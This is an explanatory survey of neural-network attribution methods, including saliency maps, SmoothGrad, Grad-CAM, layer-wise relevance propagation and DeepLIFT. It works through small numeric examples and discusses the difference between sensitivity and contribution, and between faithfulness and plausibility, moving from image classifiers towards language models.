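# Gradient and relevance attribution methods: from image classifiers to language models

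## What an attribution method computes

An attribution method explains one output of a trained neural network by giving each part of the input, such as a pixel of a photograph or a word of a sentence, a number for its contribution to that output. In most methods, a positive number means the part raised the output and a negative number means the part lowered it. Plotted in colour over a photograph, the numbers form a heat map. Researchers developed the best-known methods between 2010 and 2017, mostly for image classifiers, and have since applied them to language models, whose output is a text of many words.

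People want such scores because a network can be right for bad reasons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An accuracy figure gives no hint of that, whereas a map of the pixels that counted might. (The word "attribution" also names the tracing of an output back to training examples, a different problem that Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call data attribution.)

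### One function, one number

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

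The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "car" become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

An attribution method explains a single number, the target score, which someone has to choose first. For classifiers this is usually the output for the correct class, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. That output can be the logit or the probability, and the two can lead to different attributions. Suppose a patch of the image lowers the "cat" logit from 1 to 0 and changes no other logit. The probability of "dog" rises from 0.67 to 0.79, while the "dog" logit stays at 2. The patch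 therefore deserves credit for "dog" only if the target score is the probability.

Many attribution methods use the gradient, which gives, for each input number, how fast the target score rises when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all these rates in one backward pass through the network. The obvious alternative is leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time, reruns the network and records the change in the target score. This takes an extra run for every feature, so it is slow for large inputs.

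Wang and colleagues define an attribution method as a function that takes the network f and an input x of d numbers and returns d importance scores. They point out that infinitely many sets of scores fit this definition, because there are d unknowns and only one known quantity, f(x). Even requiring the scores to add up to f(x) gives only one equation. Every method therefore needs further assumptions about what a fair share is, and much of the disagreement between methods comes from those assumptions.

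### Pixels and tokens

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a typical image classifier of the period. Its input is a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. The network runs once per picture, passing these numbers through a stack of layers with ReLUs to produce 1,000 logits, one per class. A softmax then converts the logits into a single probability distribution over the classes.

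Most current language models are transformers, and they work differently. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an entry in a learned table, its embedding, and this vector of numbers is what enters the network. Every layer then updates the vector at each position in two ways:

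- Attention adds in a weighted sum of transformed vectors from that position and the ones before it. The weights sum to one, and the layer computes them from the vectors themselves.
- A small feed-forward network processes each position on its own and adds its result.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those into probabilities for the next token. The generating program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … y_T to a prompt x is then a product with one factor per step:

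p(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, for example, have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025), and each token's vector has 2,880 numbers (*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, 2026).

| | Image classifier (2014) | Text generator (gpt-oss) |
|---|---|---|
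| Unit that gets a score | pixel | token |
| Numbers per unit | 3 | 2,880 |
| Meaning of one number | amount of one colour | none that a person can read off |
| Logits per run | 1,000 | 201,088 |
| Runs per answer | 1 | 1 per generated token |
| Origin of the input | a photograph | the prompt, plus what the model has already generated |

A 200-token answer has 200 possible target scores, one for each token. The input for the last score includes the 199 tokens generated before it, called the generated prefix. Each of those 199 tokens is both an output and an input, and *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) starts from this dual role.

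Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, advise against treating a transformer's attention weights as attributions, even though they provide a number for each token. A weight describes one point in the computation, and the vector it applies to may already contain information from other tokens. Gradients cover the whole path from the input embedding to the target score.

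### Sensitivity and contribution

"How important is this feature?" can mean two things, and a linear model is the easiest place to see them separate. Take

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and, with Ancona and colleagues, let f be a person's capital in ten years and the two x's the sums they invest today. The weights are 1.05 and 10. The person puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, and ends up with $115,000.

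Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the feature changed. Here it is the weight: an extra dollar adds $1.05 in the first investment and $10 in the second. This number is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. Contribution is how much of the output the feature supplies, which is the weight times the value. The first investment supplies $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. The two measures rank the investments in opposite order, each by a factor of about ten, and neither ranking is wrong.

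The same distinction applies to images. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes what makes a picture more or less a car from what makes it a car. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) includes a photograph of a scooter in which the empty street gets high sensitivity scores. These scores correctly measure sensitivity, because painting something like a motorbike onto the street would raise the "scooter" score, even though the street contributes little to the photograph's actual score.

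In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of a linear model's weights. A saliency map, in the narrow sense, is an image of the gradient's size at each pixel, and it measures how sensitive the target score is to each pixel. The simplest estimate of contribution is gradient×input, which multiplies each input value by the gradient of the target score with respect to that value. In a linear model, this product is exactly w times x.

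A pixel has three numbers and a token has thousands, so text needs an extra step to reduce each token's values to a single number. Bastings and Filippova describe the usual methods. Sensitivity is the length of the gradient vector at the token. Contribution is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. With a toy embedding of (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.5, 3), the sensitivity is about 3.04 and the contribution is 1 − 3 = −2. The score responds strongly to changes in this token, and the token as it stands lowers the score. Sensitivity alone can't show that the token lowers the score, because a length is never negative.

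Unlike sensitivity, contribution also depends on where zero lies. Suppose the investor's bank records the first investment as the amount above a customary $90,000. The value drops to $10,000 and the contribution to $10,500, and the other $94,500 becomes part of a constant that belongs to no feature. The slope is still 1.05. The position of zero matters for images because Simonyan and Zisserman subtract the average colour of the training set from every pixel, so zero in their network stands for an average colour and black is a negative number. Some methods use an explicit reference point, called the baseline. It is harder to say what zero should stand for in an embedding, because the all-zeros vector is not the embedding of any word.

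In a linear model, setting an input to zero lowers the output by the gradient times the input. This need not hold in a nonlinear network. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so gradient×input is also 0, yet setting x to zero would reduce the output to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) object to plain gradients for this reason in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. When a network is confident, its output may well be flat in this way, and the gradient is then smallest for the evidence that determined the output.

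Biases cause an error in the other direction. For f(x) = ReLU(3x − 2) at x = 1, the output is 1 but gradient×input is 3. Montavon and colleagues show that the scores always add up to the output if the network has only ReLUs and no biases, because doubling the input then doubles the output.

Products are even harder to attribute. If f = x₁x₂, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the output is 6, but gradient×input gives 6 to each feature, for a total of 12. Leave-one-out also gives 6 to each, since removing either one brings the output to zero. It is hard to call this a defect of the methods, because the output depends on both features together and any division of it is partly a convention. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for leave-one-out, gradient×input and three other methods, the scores of every set of features add up to the effect of removing that set only where the model behaves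 linearly. One number per feature is not enough to record interactions. Transformers contain many products, since attention multiplies weights by vectors and computes both from the input.

Nonlinearity also makes the choice of target score matter. Nguyen tested this with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients over a series of inputs. The test used 120 short factual questions on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open language model, and changed only the target score. The rankings of prompt tokens for the logit and for the log-probability of the same output token had a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order. For the log-probability and the probability, the correlation was 0.47, even though taking a logarithm never changes which output token is most likely. The logit and log-probability rankings differ because the log-probability also depends on the logits of all the other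 tokens. The log-probability and probability rankings differ because of the averaging. At any single input, the two gradients differ only by a common factor, the output token's probability, and would rank the prompt tokens the same way, but that factor changes along the series.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution question can have many defensible answers, and looking at a map is not a reliable way to judge whether it is a good one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. The husky classifier relied on the snow, so a map that highlights the snow is faithful even though it looks wrong. A map that neatly outlines the animal's face would look more convincing, but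 it would be misleading.

Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's actual reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since it gives the judge unjustified confidence in the prediction. They conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

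An attribution method can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking maps and do better at their task, though no map contained any information about how the model worked. The scores therefore have to be tested against the model itself, for instance by removing the highest-scored features and measuring how far the target score falls. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method is strictly faithful, and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and inputs. That seems right, because a single number per feature has to leave out so much.

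Image classifiers suited the early attribution methods. A classifier had one output to explain, and its features came from outside the network. Its pixel values could also be faded smoothly to a blank image, and every intermediate step was still an image of sorts. The history below covers which of these assumptions still hold when the output is generated text.

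## 2010–2017: Gradient maps for image classifiers

The use of gradients to explain single predictions is older than the deep networks that made it popular. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (the journal version followed in 2010), considered any classifier that outputs a probability p(x) for a class. Their explanation of an input x₀ is the gradient of that probability:

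η(x₀) = ∇p(x), taken at x = x₀

For classifiers that return only a label, they train a second, smooth classifier to imitate the first and take its gradient instead.

Their most informative test came from chemistry. They trained a model on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, describing each compound by how often it contains each of 142 molecular substructures. They then computed gradients for 4,512 other compounds and ranked the substructures by average gradient. Nine of ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations ranked near the top, while the five known to counteract mutations had an average rank of 138. Individual gradients also showed that epoxides, which make most molecules more dangerous, had almost no effect on the prediction for steroids, an exception toxicologists had reported in 1983. Few later papers could check their maps against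 anything like this independent list of known substructures. The list describes chemistry rather than the model, however, so a mismatch could have come from either the model or the gradient.

Baehrens and colleagues also ran into the problem that the gradient is zero where the probability peaks, because the output is flat there. This problem, called saturation, later motivated integrated gradients.

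### The saliency map

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the gradient to a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each place. Max-pooling layers shrink these maps by keeping only the largest number in each small block.

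The argument starts from a linear classifier, whose score for class c is S_c(I) = wᵀI + b for an image I. Close to a particular image I₀, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates a deep network by a function of the same form:

S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + wᵀ(I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

Each pixel has three entries in w, one per colour channel k, and the map keeps the largest absolute value:

M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|

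A pixel with gradient entries 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 therefore scores 0.7, and the sign is lost.

Simonyan and colleagues used the logit as S_c, not the softmax probability. Their reason came from another experiment in the same paper, in which they adjusted an image to maximize the network's score for a class. They wanted the image to show the class itself, but the softmax probability can also be raised by lowering the other classes' logits. When they tried maximizing the probability, the images were less striking.

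For saliency maps the choice is harder to defend. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, write out the gradient of the probability p_c, which rearranges to:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ ∂Sᵢ/∂x)

The bracket compares the effect of x on the logit of class c with its average effect on all the logits. A pixel that raises every logit equally gets a score of zero, which is right for explaining why the network chose this class over the others. The logit gradient gives it a high score. But when p_c is close to 1, the average is almost the same as ∂S_c/∂x, so the whole expression shrinks towards zero. Lerma and Lucas generally favour the probability, but accept logits for methods that suffer from such vanishing gradients.

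Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, take the objection further by showing that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇g to every logit gradient. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore have completely different saliency maps. They hypothesize that the maps of ordinary networks resemble objects because the logits also encode, as a by-product of training, how typical an image is of its class. Gradient maps became clearer when training strengthened this property and worse when training weakened it. If they are right, a logit map partly shows what the class looks like rather than what the network uses to tell it from other classes.

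### A test against boxes

Simonyan and colleagues used the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge to score their saliency maps. Entrants made five guesses per image, each with a class and a box around the object, and at least one guess had to get both right. For each guessed class, Simonyan and colleagues took the pixels in the top 5% of the saliency map as samples of the object and those in the bottom 30% as samples of the background. They then used a colour-based segmentation program to extend the two regions, and drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object region.

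This procedure had an error rate of 46.4%, although the network had learned from class labels alone. *OverFeat* (2013), the winner, trained its network on bounding boxes and had an error rate of 29.9%. A fully supervised system that the Oxford group entered in 2012 had an error rate of 50.0%. Misclassification accounts for a good part of the 46.4%, since the network's five guesses missed the correct class on 17.7% of validation images.

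The result shows that high gradients tend to fall on the object. It is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, partly because the colour segmentation helped locate the object. A faithful map of the husky classifier would also have failed this localisation test, because its box would have surrounded the snow instead of the animal.

### Three ways back through a ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a DeconvNet to find which pattern in an image activates a given unit deep inside a network. The DeconvNet starts from that unit and runs the layers in reverse. It undoes max-pooling by returning each number to the position that held the maximum, applies a ReLU to the result, and then applies the flipped filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same as backpropagation except at the ReLUs.

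In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a network without max-pooling, so DeconvNet had no recorded positions to use and failed to produce recognisable structure for the higher layers. Their alternative, guided backpropagation, applies both the gradient's condition and DeconvNet's. The table follows four units, A to D, through one ReLU layer.

| | Passes the signal if | A | B | C | D |
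|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input on the forward pass | | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal arriving from above | | 5 | 4 | −6 | −3 |
| Plain gradient | input > 0 | 5 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| DeconvNet | signal > 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | both > 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the plain gradient keeps the signal from unit C, which is active and lowers the score. Wang and colleagues list the inability to show negative influence as a clear drawback of DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. Unit B is inactive, so a tiny change in its input has no effect on the output, yet DeconvNet passes its signal on. Springenberg and colleagues themselves point out that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. However, guided backpropagation produces a much sharper picture, with crisp outlines of eyes, ears and fur.

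### Covering parts of the image

Zeiler and Fergus also used a method that needs no gradient. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered that probability, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. A unit can therefore be strongly active without the answer depending on it.

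Occlusion applies leave-one-out to patches of an image, and it is slow for the same reason: the model must run again for each patch. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) note in *Saliency Strikes Back* that covering one region at a time also misses combinations of regions. For example, if a classifier can identify a car from either of its two headlights, covering just one changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

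### Why raw maps look noisy

Saliency maps usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background as well as the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested in *SmoothGrad* that this happens because the gradient changes too quickly between nearly identical images. They gradually added a small amount of noise to an image, too little for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly.

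This is what one would expect of a ReLU network, which consists of many linear pieces joined at kinks. Imagine a function that zigzags upwards in tiny steps of equal width, with slopes of 11 and −9 in turn. Over any noticeable distance it rises with a slope of 1, but its gradient is never 1. Averaging the gradient over many nearby points recovers the overall slope, and SmoothGrad does the same for images:

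M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

M is the original map and each εₖ is a fresh set of random pixel changes. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), some of the noisy copies have pixel values outside the valid range, which adds new noise to the map.

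Muzellec and colleagues trace much of the speckle to the architecture. On the backward pass, max-pooling sends the whole signal to the position that held the maximum and zero to its neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. An untrained network showed a similar effect, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced it. When they removed the finest detail from the gradient, it still predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well.

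Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested whether the scattered pixels matter to the network by replacing the top left corner of every training image with random noise. The corner then carried no information about the class, and the network learned to classify about as accurately as before. Its saliency maps still had nonzero values in the corner, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that the maps can be inaccurate.

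That conclusion seems too strong, because the gradient in the corner may correctly measure sensitivity but not contribution, as it did for the empty street in the scooter photograph. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses SmoothGrad and treats the origin of the noise as uncertain.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided pixel noise by stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Its feature maps respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects, and still keep track of where they are. The method first gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight, which is the average gradient of the class logit over the map's Z positions:

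αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one feature map responds to dog faces and has weight 0.5, while another responds to cat fur and has weight −0.4. A position with activations of 3 and 0 scores 1.5. A position with activations of 1 and 2 scores 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which the final ReLU changes to 0. The ReLU removes negative scores because those positions probably belong to other classes, and the maps located objects less well without it.

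An earlier method, class activation mapping, works in a similar way but only for networks that average the last feature maps and feed the averages straight into the output layer. Grad-CAM does not require this design or any retraining, but its maps are coarse. For a typical network of the time, the map has 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the map and multiply it by the guided backpropagation map, a combination they call Guided Grad-CAM.

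On the same network, VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a top-5 localisation error of 46.41%, compared with 51.46% for gradient maps. Selvaraju and colleagues also took images containing objects of two classes, showed 43 crowd workers a map for one class, and asked which class it was for. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation, no better than guessing, and 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM also agreed with occlusion better than guided backpropagation did, though its rank correlation was only 0.254, compared with 0.168.

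A case study in the Grad-CAM paper shows how a map can help find a fault. A classifier trained to distinguish doctors from nurses scored only 82% on a more balanced test set, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. More balanced data might have helped anyway, but the map gave them a reason to check the gender balance.

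### Shared assumptions

Gradient methods assume that inputs vary continuously, as pixel brightness does. A molecule can only contain a whole number of epoxide groups, so the chemistry experiment used the gradient to estimate the effect of adding one. This worked, perhaps because the model's predictions changed smoothly between whole numbers.

SmoothGrad and occlusion also assume that altered images are still meaningful inputs. A photograph with a grey square on it is unlike the training photographs. If the probability falls, the covered part may have been important, or the square itself may have disturbed the network, and a single test can't show which.

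The third assumption is that people can judge a map by eye. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they inspected 200 images and checked whether the highlights fell on the object. The display also affects this judgement, because a few pixels have such large gradients that a map can look almost entirely black unless the plotting program caps the highest values. Guided backpropagation shows most clearly that appearance can mislead. Its maps were often the sharpest, yet study participants could not tell which class they were for, and later tests found that the maps barely depend on the network's upper-layer weights.

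## 2015–2019: Passing the score backwards through the network (LRP and DeepLIFT)

A gradient describes how the target score responds to small changes in the input. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted to divide up the score itself, arguing that the gradient at an image has no direct relation to the size of the score there.

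Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), works backwards from the output. The output neuron starts with an amount of "relevance" equal to the target score. LRP divides this amount among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each of their shares among the neurons below them, and continues until all of it has reached the pixels. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, a requirement known as conservation:

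f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ (upper layer) = Σᵢ Rᵢ (layer below) = … = Σₚ Rₚ (pixels)

### Rules for dividing relevance

During the forward pass, neuron i sends neuron j the contribution zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, its activation times the connecting weight. Neuron j adds up these contributions and its bias to get zⱼ. The basic LRP rule divides j's relevance in the same proportions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the neurons it feeds. A ReLU needs no separate rule, because relevance passes through it unchanged. Biases also take a share of the relevance, and that share does not reach the inputs. For ReLU(3x − 2) at x = 1, the basic rule assigns 3 to x and −2 to the bias.

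The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron receives 3 and −2.99, the total is 0.01 and the inputs get 300 and −299 times the neuron's relevance. The ε rule prevents this by adding a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ. Because ε absorbs some relevance, conservation no longer holds exactly.

Another option is to treat positive and negative contributions separately. The αβ rule multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by −β, with α − β = 1 in the notation of later papers. Samek and colleagues recommend α = 2 and β = 1 for sharp heat maps. With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions pass relevance on:

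Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ, where z⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise

The table applies each rule to a neuron with a relevance of 1 whose two inputs contribute 3 and −2.

| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Positive-only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### A worked network

Differences at single neurons add up. Take the input x = (1, 2) and this network:

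h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) = 1

y = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5

Under the basic rule, h₁ and h₂ receive relevance equal to their contributions to y, 6 and −1. Inputs x₁ and x₂ contribute 1 and 2 to h₁, so its relevance of 6 splits into 2 and 4. They contribute 3 and −2 to h₂, so its relevance of −1 splits into −3 and 2. The totals are −1 for x₁ and 6 for x₂.

Gradient×input gives the same answer. Both ReLUs are active, so near this input y = 2(x₁ + x₂) − (3x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂. The gradient is (−1, 3), and multiplying by the input gives (−1, 6).

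The positive-only rule gives h₂ nothing because h₂ lowers the output. All 5 units go to h₁, which passes about 1.67 to x₁ and 3.33 to x₂. Both attributions sum to 5 but give x₁ opposite signs.

Either sign is defensible for x₁'s score here, because a small increase in x₁ lowers y, but setting x₁ to zero also lowers y, from 5 to 4. The positive-only rule doesn't account for both effects, since it ignores h₂. If the weight on h₂ were −5 instead of −1, the output would be 1, and setting x₁ to zero would raise it to 4, so x₁ would clearly be lowering the output. The positive-only rule would still give x₁ a positive score, 0.33, and x₂ a score of 0.67, the same one-to-two split as before.

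### What conservation leaves open

Bach and colleagues themselves warned that conservation doesn't determine a unique decomposition or guarantee a meaningful one. Their counterexample divides a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's contribution. If two features contribute 6 and −1, they receive relevance values of about 4.29 and 0.71. These correctly sum to 5, but the second feature appears to support a decision it counted against.

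*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives even simpler cases. Conservation holds if the score is spread evenly over all the pixels, and also if all of it is assigned to the first pixel. The content of an LRP map therefore comes from the rule. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, so a reader can't tell from the name alone how a map was made.

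### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues conceded that the choice of rule had so far been mainly heuristic, and looked for a derivation. They started from a Taylor expansion around a root point x̃, an input where the score is zero:

f(x) ≈ Σₚ (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ)

Each term of the sum is one pixel's relevance. Ideally, the root point x̃ is the same picture without the object. For a photograph of a building, x̃ might be a copy with the building blurred out, so that x − x̃ contains only the building. Finding such a point for a whole network is slow and may fail. Bach and colleagues had also noted that the nearest root can look identical to the original picture, because tiny changes are enough to alter a network's classification.

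Deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the expansion to one neuron at a time. It assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant:

Rⱼ = cⱼ · ReLU(Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

To find a root point, it shrinks only the inputs that contribute positively until the neuron reaches zero. In the worked network, h₂ reaches zero when x₁ falls from 1 to 2/3. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 3 and the change is 1/3, so x₁ gets 3 × 1/3 = 1, the whole activation. x₂ doesn't change, so it gets nothing. Choosing the root this way gives the positive-only rule. Other choices give other rules, including one for pixels, whose values have a minimum and a maximum.

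Montavon and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, with a network that had to detect a 0, 1, 2 or 3 next to a distracting higher digit. Deep Taylor maps preserved the total score and covered the target digit. Maps of the squared gradient also gave more relevance to the target digit than to the distractor, but put considerable relevance on the empty border.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that cⱼ cannot be constant across inputs, which weakens the derivation. In the worked network, for example, the ratio of h₁'s relevance to its activation is 5/3 ≈ 1.67, but it becomes 4/2 = 2 if x₁ is zero.

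A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear piece of the function as the input. Sixt and Landgraf checked whether root points met this condition, using 1,000 inputs to a small, untrained three-layer network with random weights. Every rule they tested produced some root points with a different gradient from the input's, and for one rule only 38.7% had the same gradient. A small network was enough because they needed only a counterexample, and deeper networks can have far more linear pieces.

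Their more basic objection is to the freedom to choose root points. They prove that if the roots stay fixed as the input moves within a linear piece, the method reduces to the gradient times the difference between input and root. If the roots move with the input, a suitable choice can justify any map. They also quote a 2019 guide to LRP that advises, among other things, asking people which kind of explanation they find most understandable. This tests plausibility but can't show that a rule is faithful.

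### Why positive-only maps lose the class

Besides lacking a sound derivation, the positive-only rule has a practical defect. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) traced this defect to the rule's algebra. Each layer redistributes relevance through a matrix of non-negative shares. The product of many such matrices is generally close to a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same final vector.

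A toy case shows how fast this happens. Suppose each layer has two neurons, A and B, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts on A, the split between A and B is 0.67 to 0.33 after one layer and 0.502 to 0.498 after five. Starting from B gives 0.498 to 0.502 after five layers. The relevance assigned to the pixels then hardly depends on which neuron it came from, even though every layer has conserved the total.

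Sixt and colleagues found the same effect in VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 16 layers of weights. On one photograph, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. The layers near the output decide between those classes, so a map that barely depends on those layers can't explain the choice. The popular setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged. Larger values of α and β avoided convergence but made the maps noisy.

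One remedy is to use the basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers below. The maps then differ between classes, but according to Sixt and Landgraf, the convolutional layers still produce a fixed pattern, which the layers above can only strengthen or weaken on a coarse grid, such as 8 × 8 cells.

### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, replaced the score with a difference. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on the actual input and on a reference input that stands for a neutral case. It records how much each neuron changes between the two runs, written Δ, and requires the contributions C of the inputs to add up to the change in the target score t:

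Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

To compute the contributions, DeepLIFT gives each connection a multiplier, which is the contribution per unit of change. In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. At a nonlinearity, the Rescale rule sets it to the change in output divided by the change in input. DeepLIFT then multiplies the multipliers along each path through the network and adds the products, as with ordinary gradients.

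These finite differences handle saturation. An example is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at x = (1, 1), with a reference of (0, 0). The output is 1 and the gradient is zero. Leave-one-out also gives zero, because either input alone keeps y at 1. From the reference to x, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5 and each input gets a score of 0.5.

DeepLIFT also prevents scores from jumping at a threshold. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, gradient×input gives x a score of 10.1, although the output is only 0.1. DeepLIFT with a reference of zero gives x a score of 0.1.

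The Rescale rule can still fail when positive and negative contributions cancel. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two numbers as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the inputs 5 and 3, the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the 3, although the output depends on both. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which averages the effect of the positive part with and without the negative part. In this example, it gives 1.5 to each input.

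In the worked network, h₂ receives 3 and −2. The positive part raises h₂ by 3 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added after the negative part, so its average effect is 2. The negative part has an average effect of −1. Carrying these effects back to the inputs gives 0 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. These are the Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each input over every possible order. In larger networks, RevealCancel only approximates the Shapley values.

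The table collects the scores for x = (1, 2). The ε in the second row is much larger than anyone would normally use.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| LRP, ε = 1 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale, reference (0, 0) | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale, reference (0, 1) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel, reference (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

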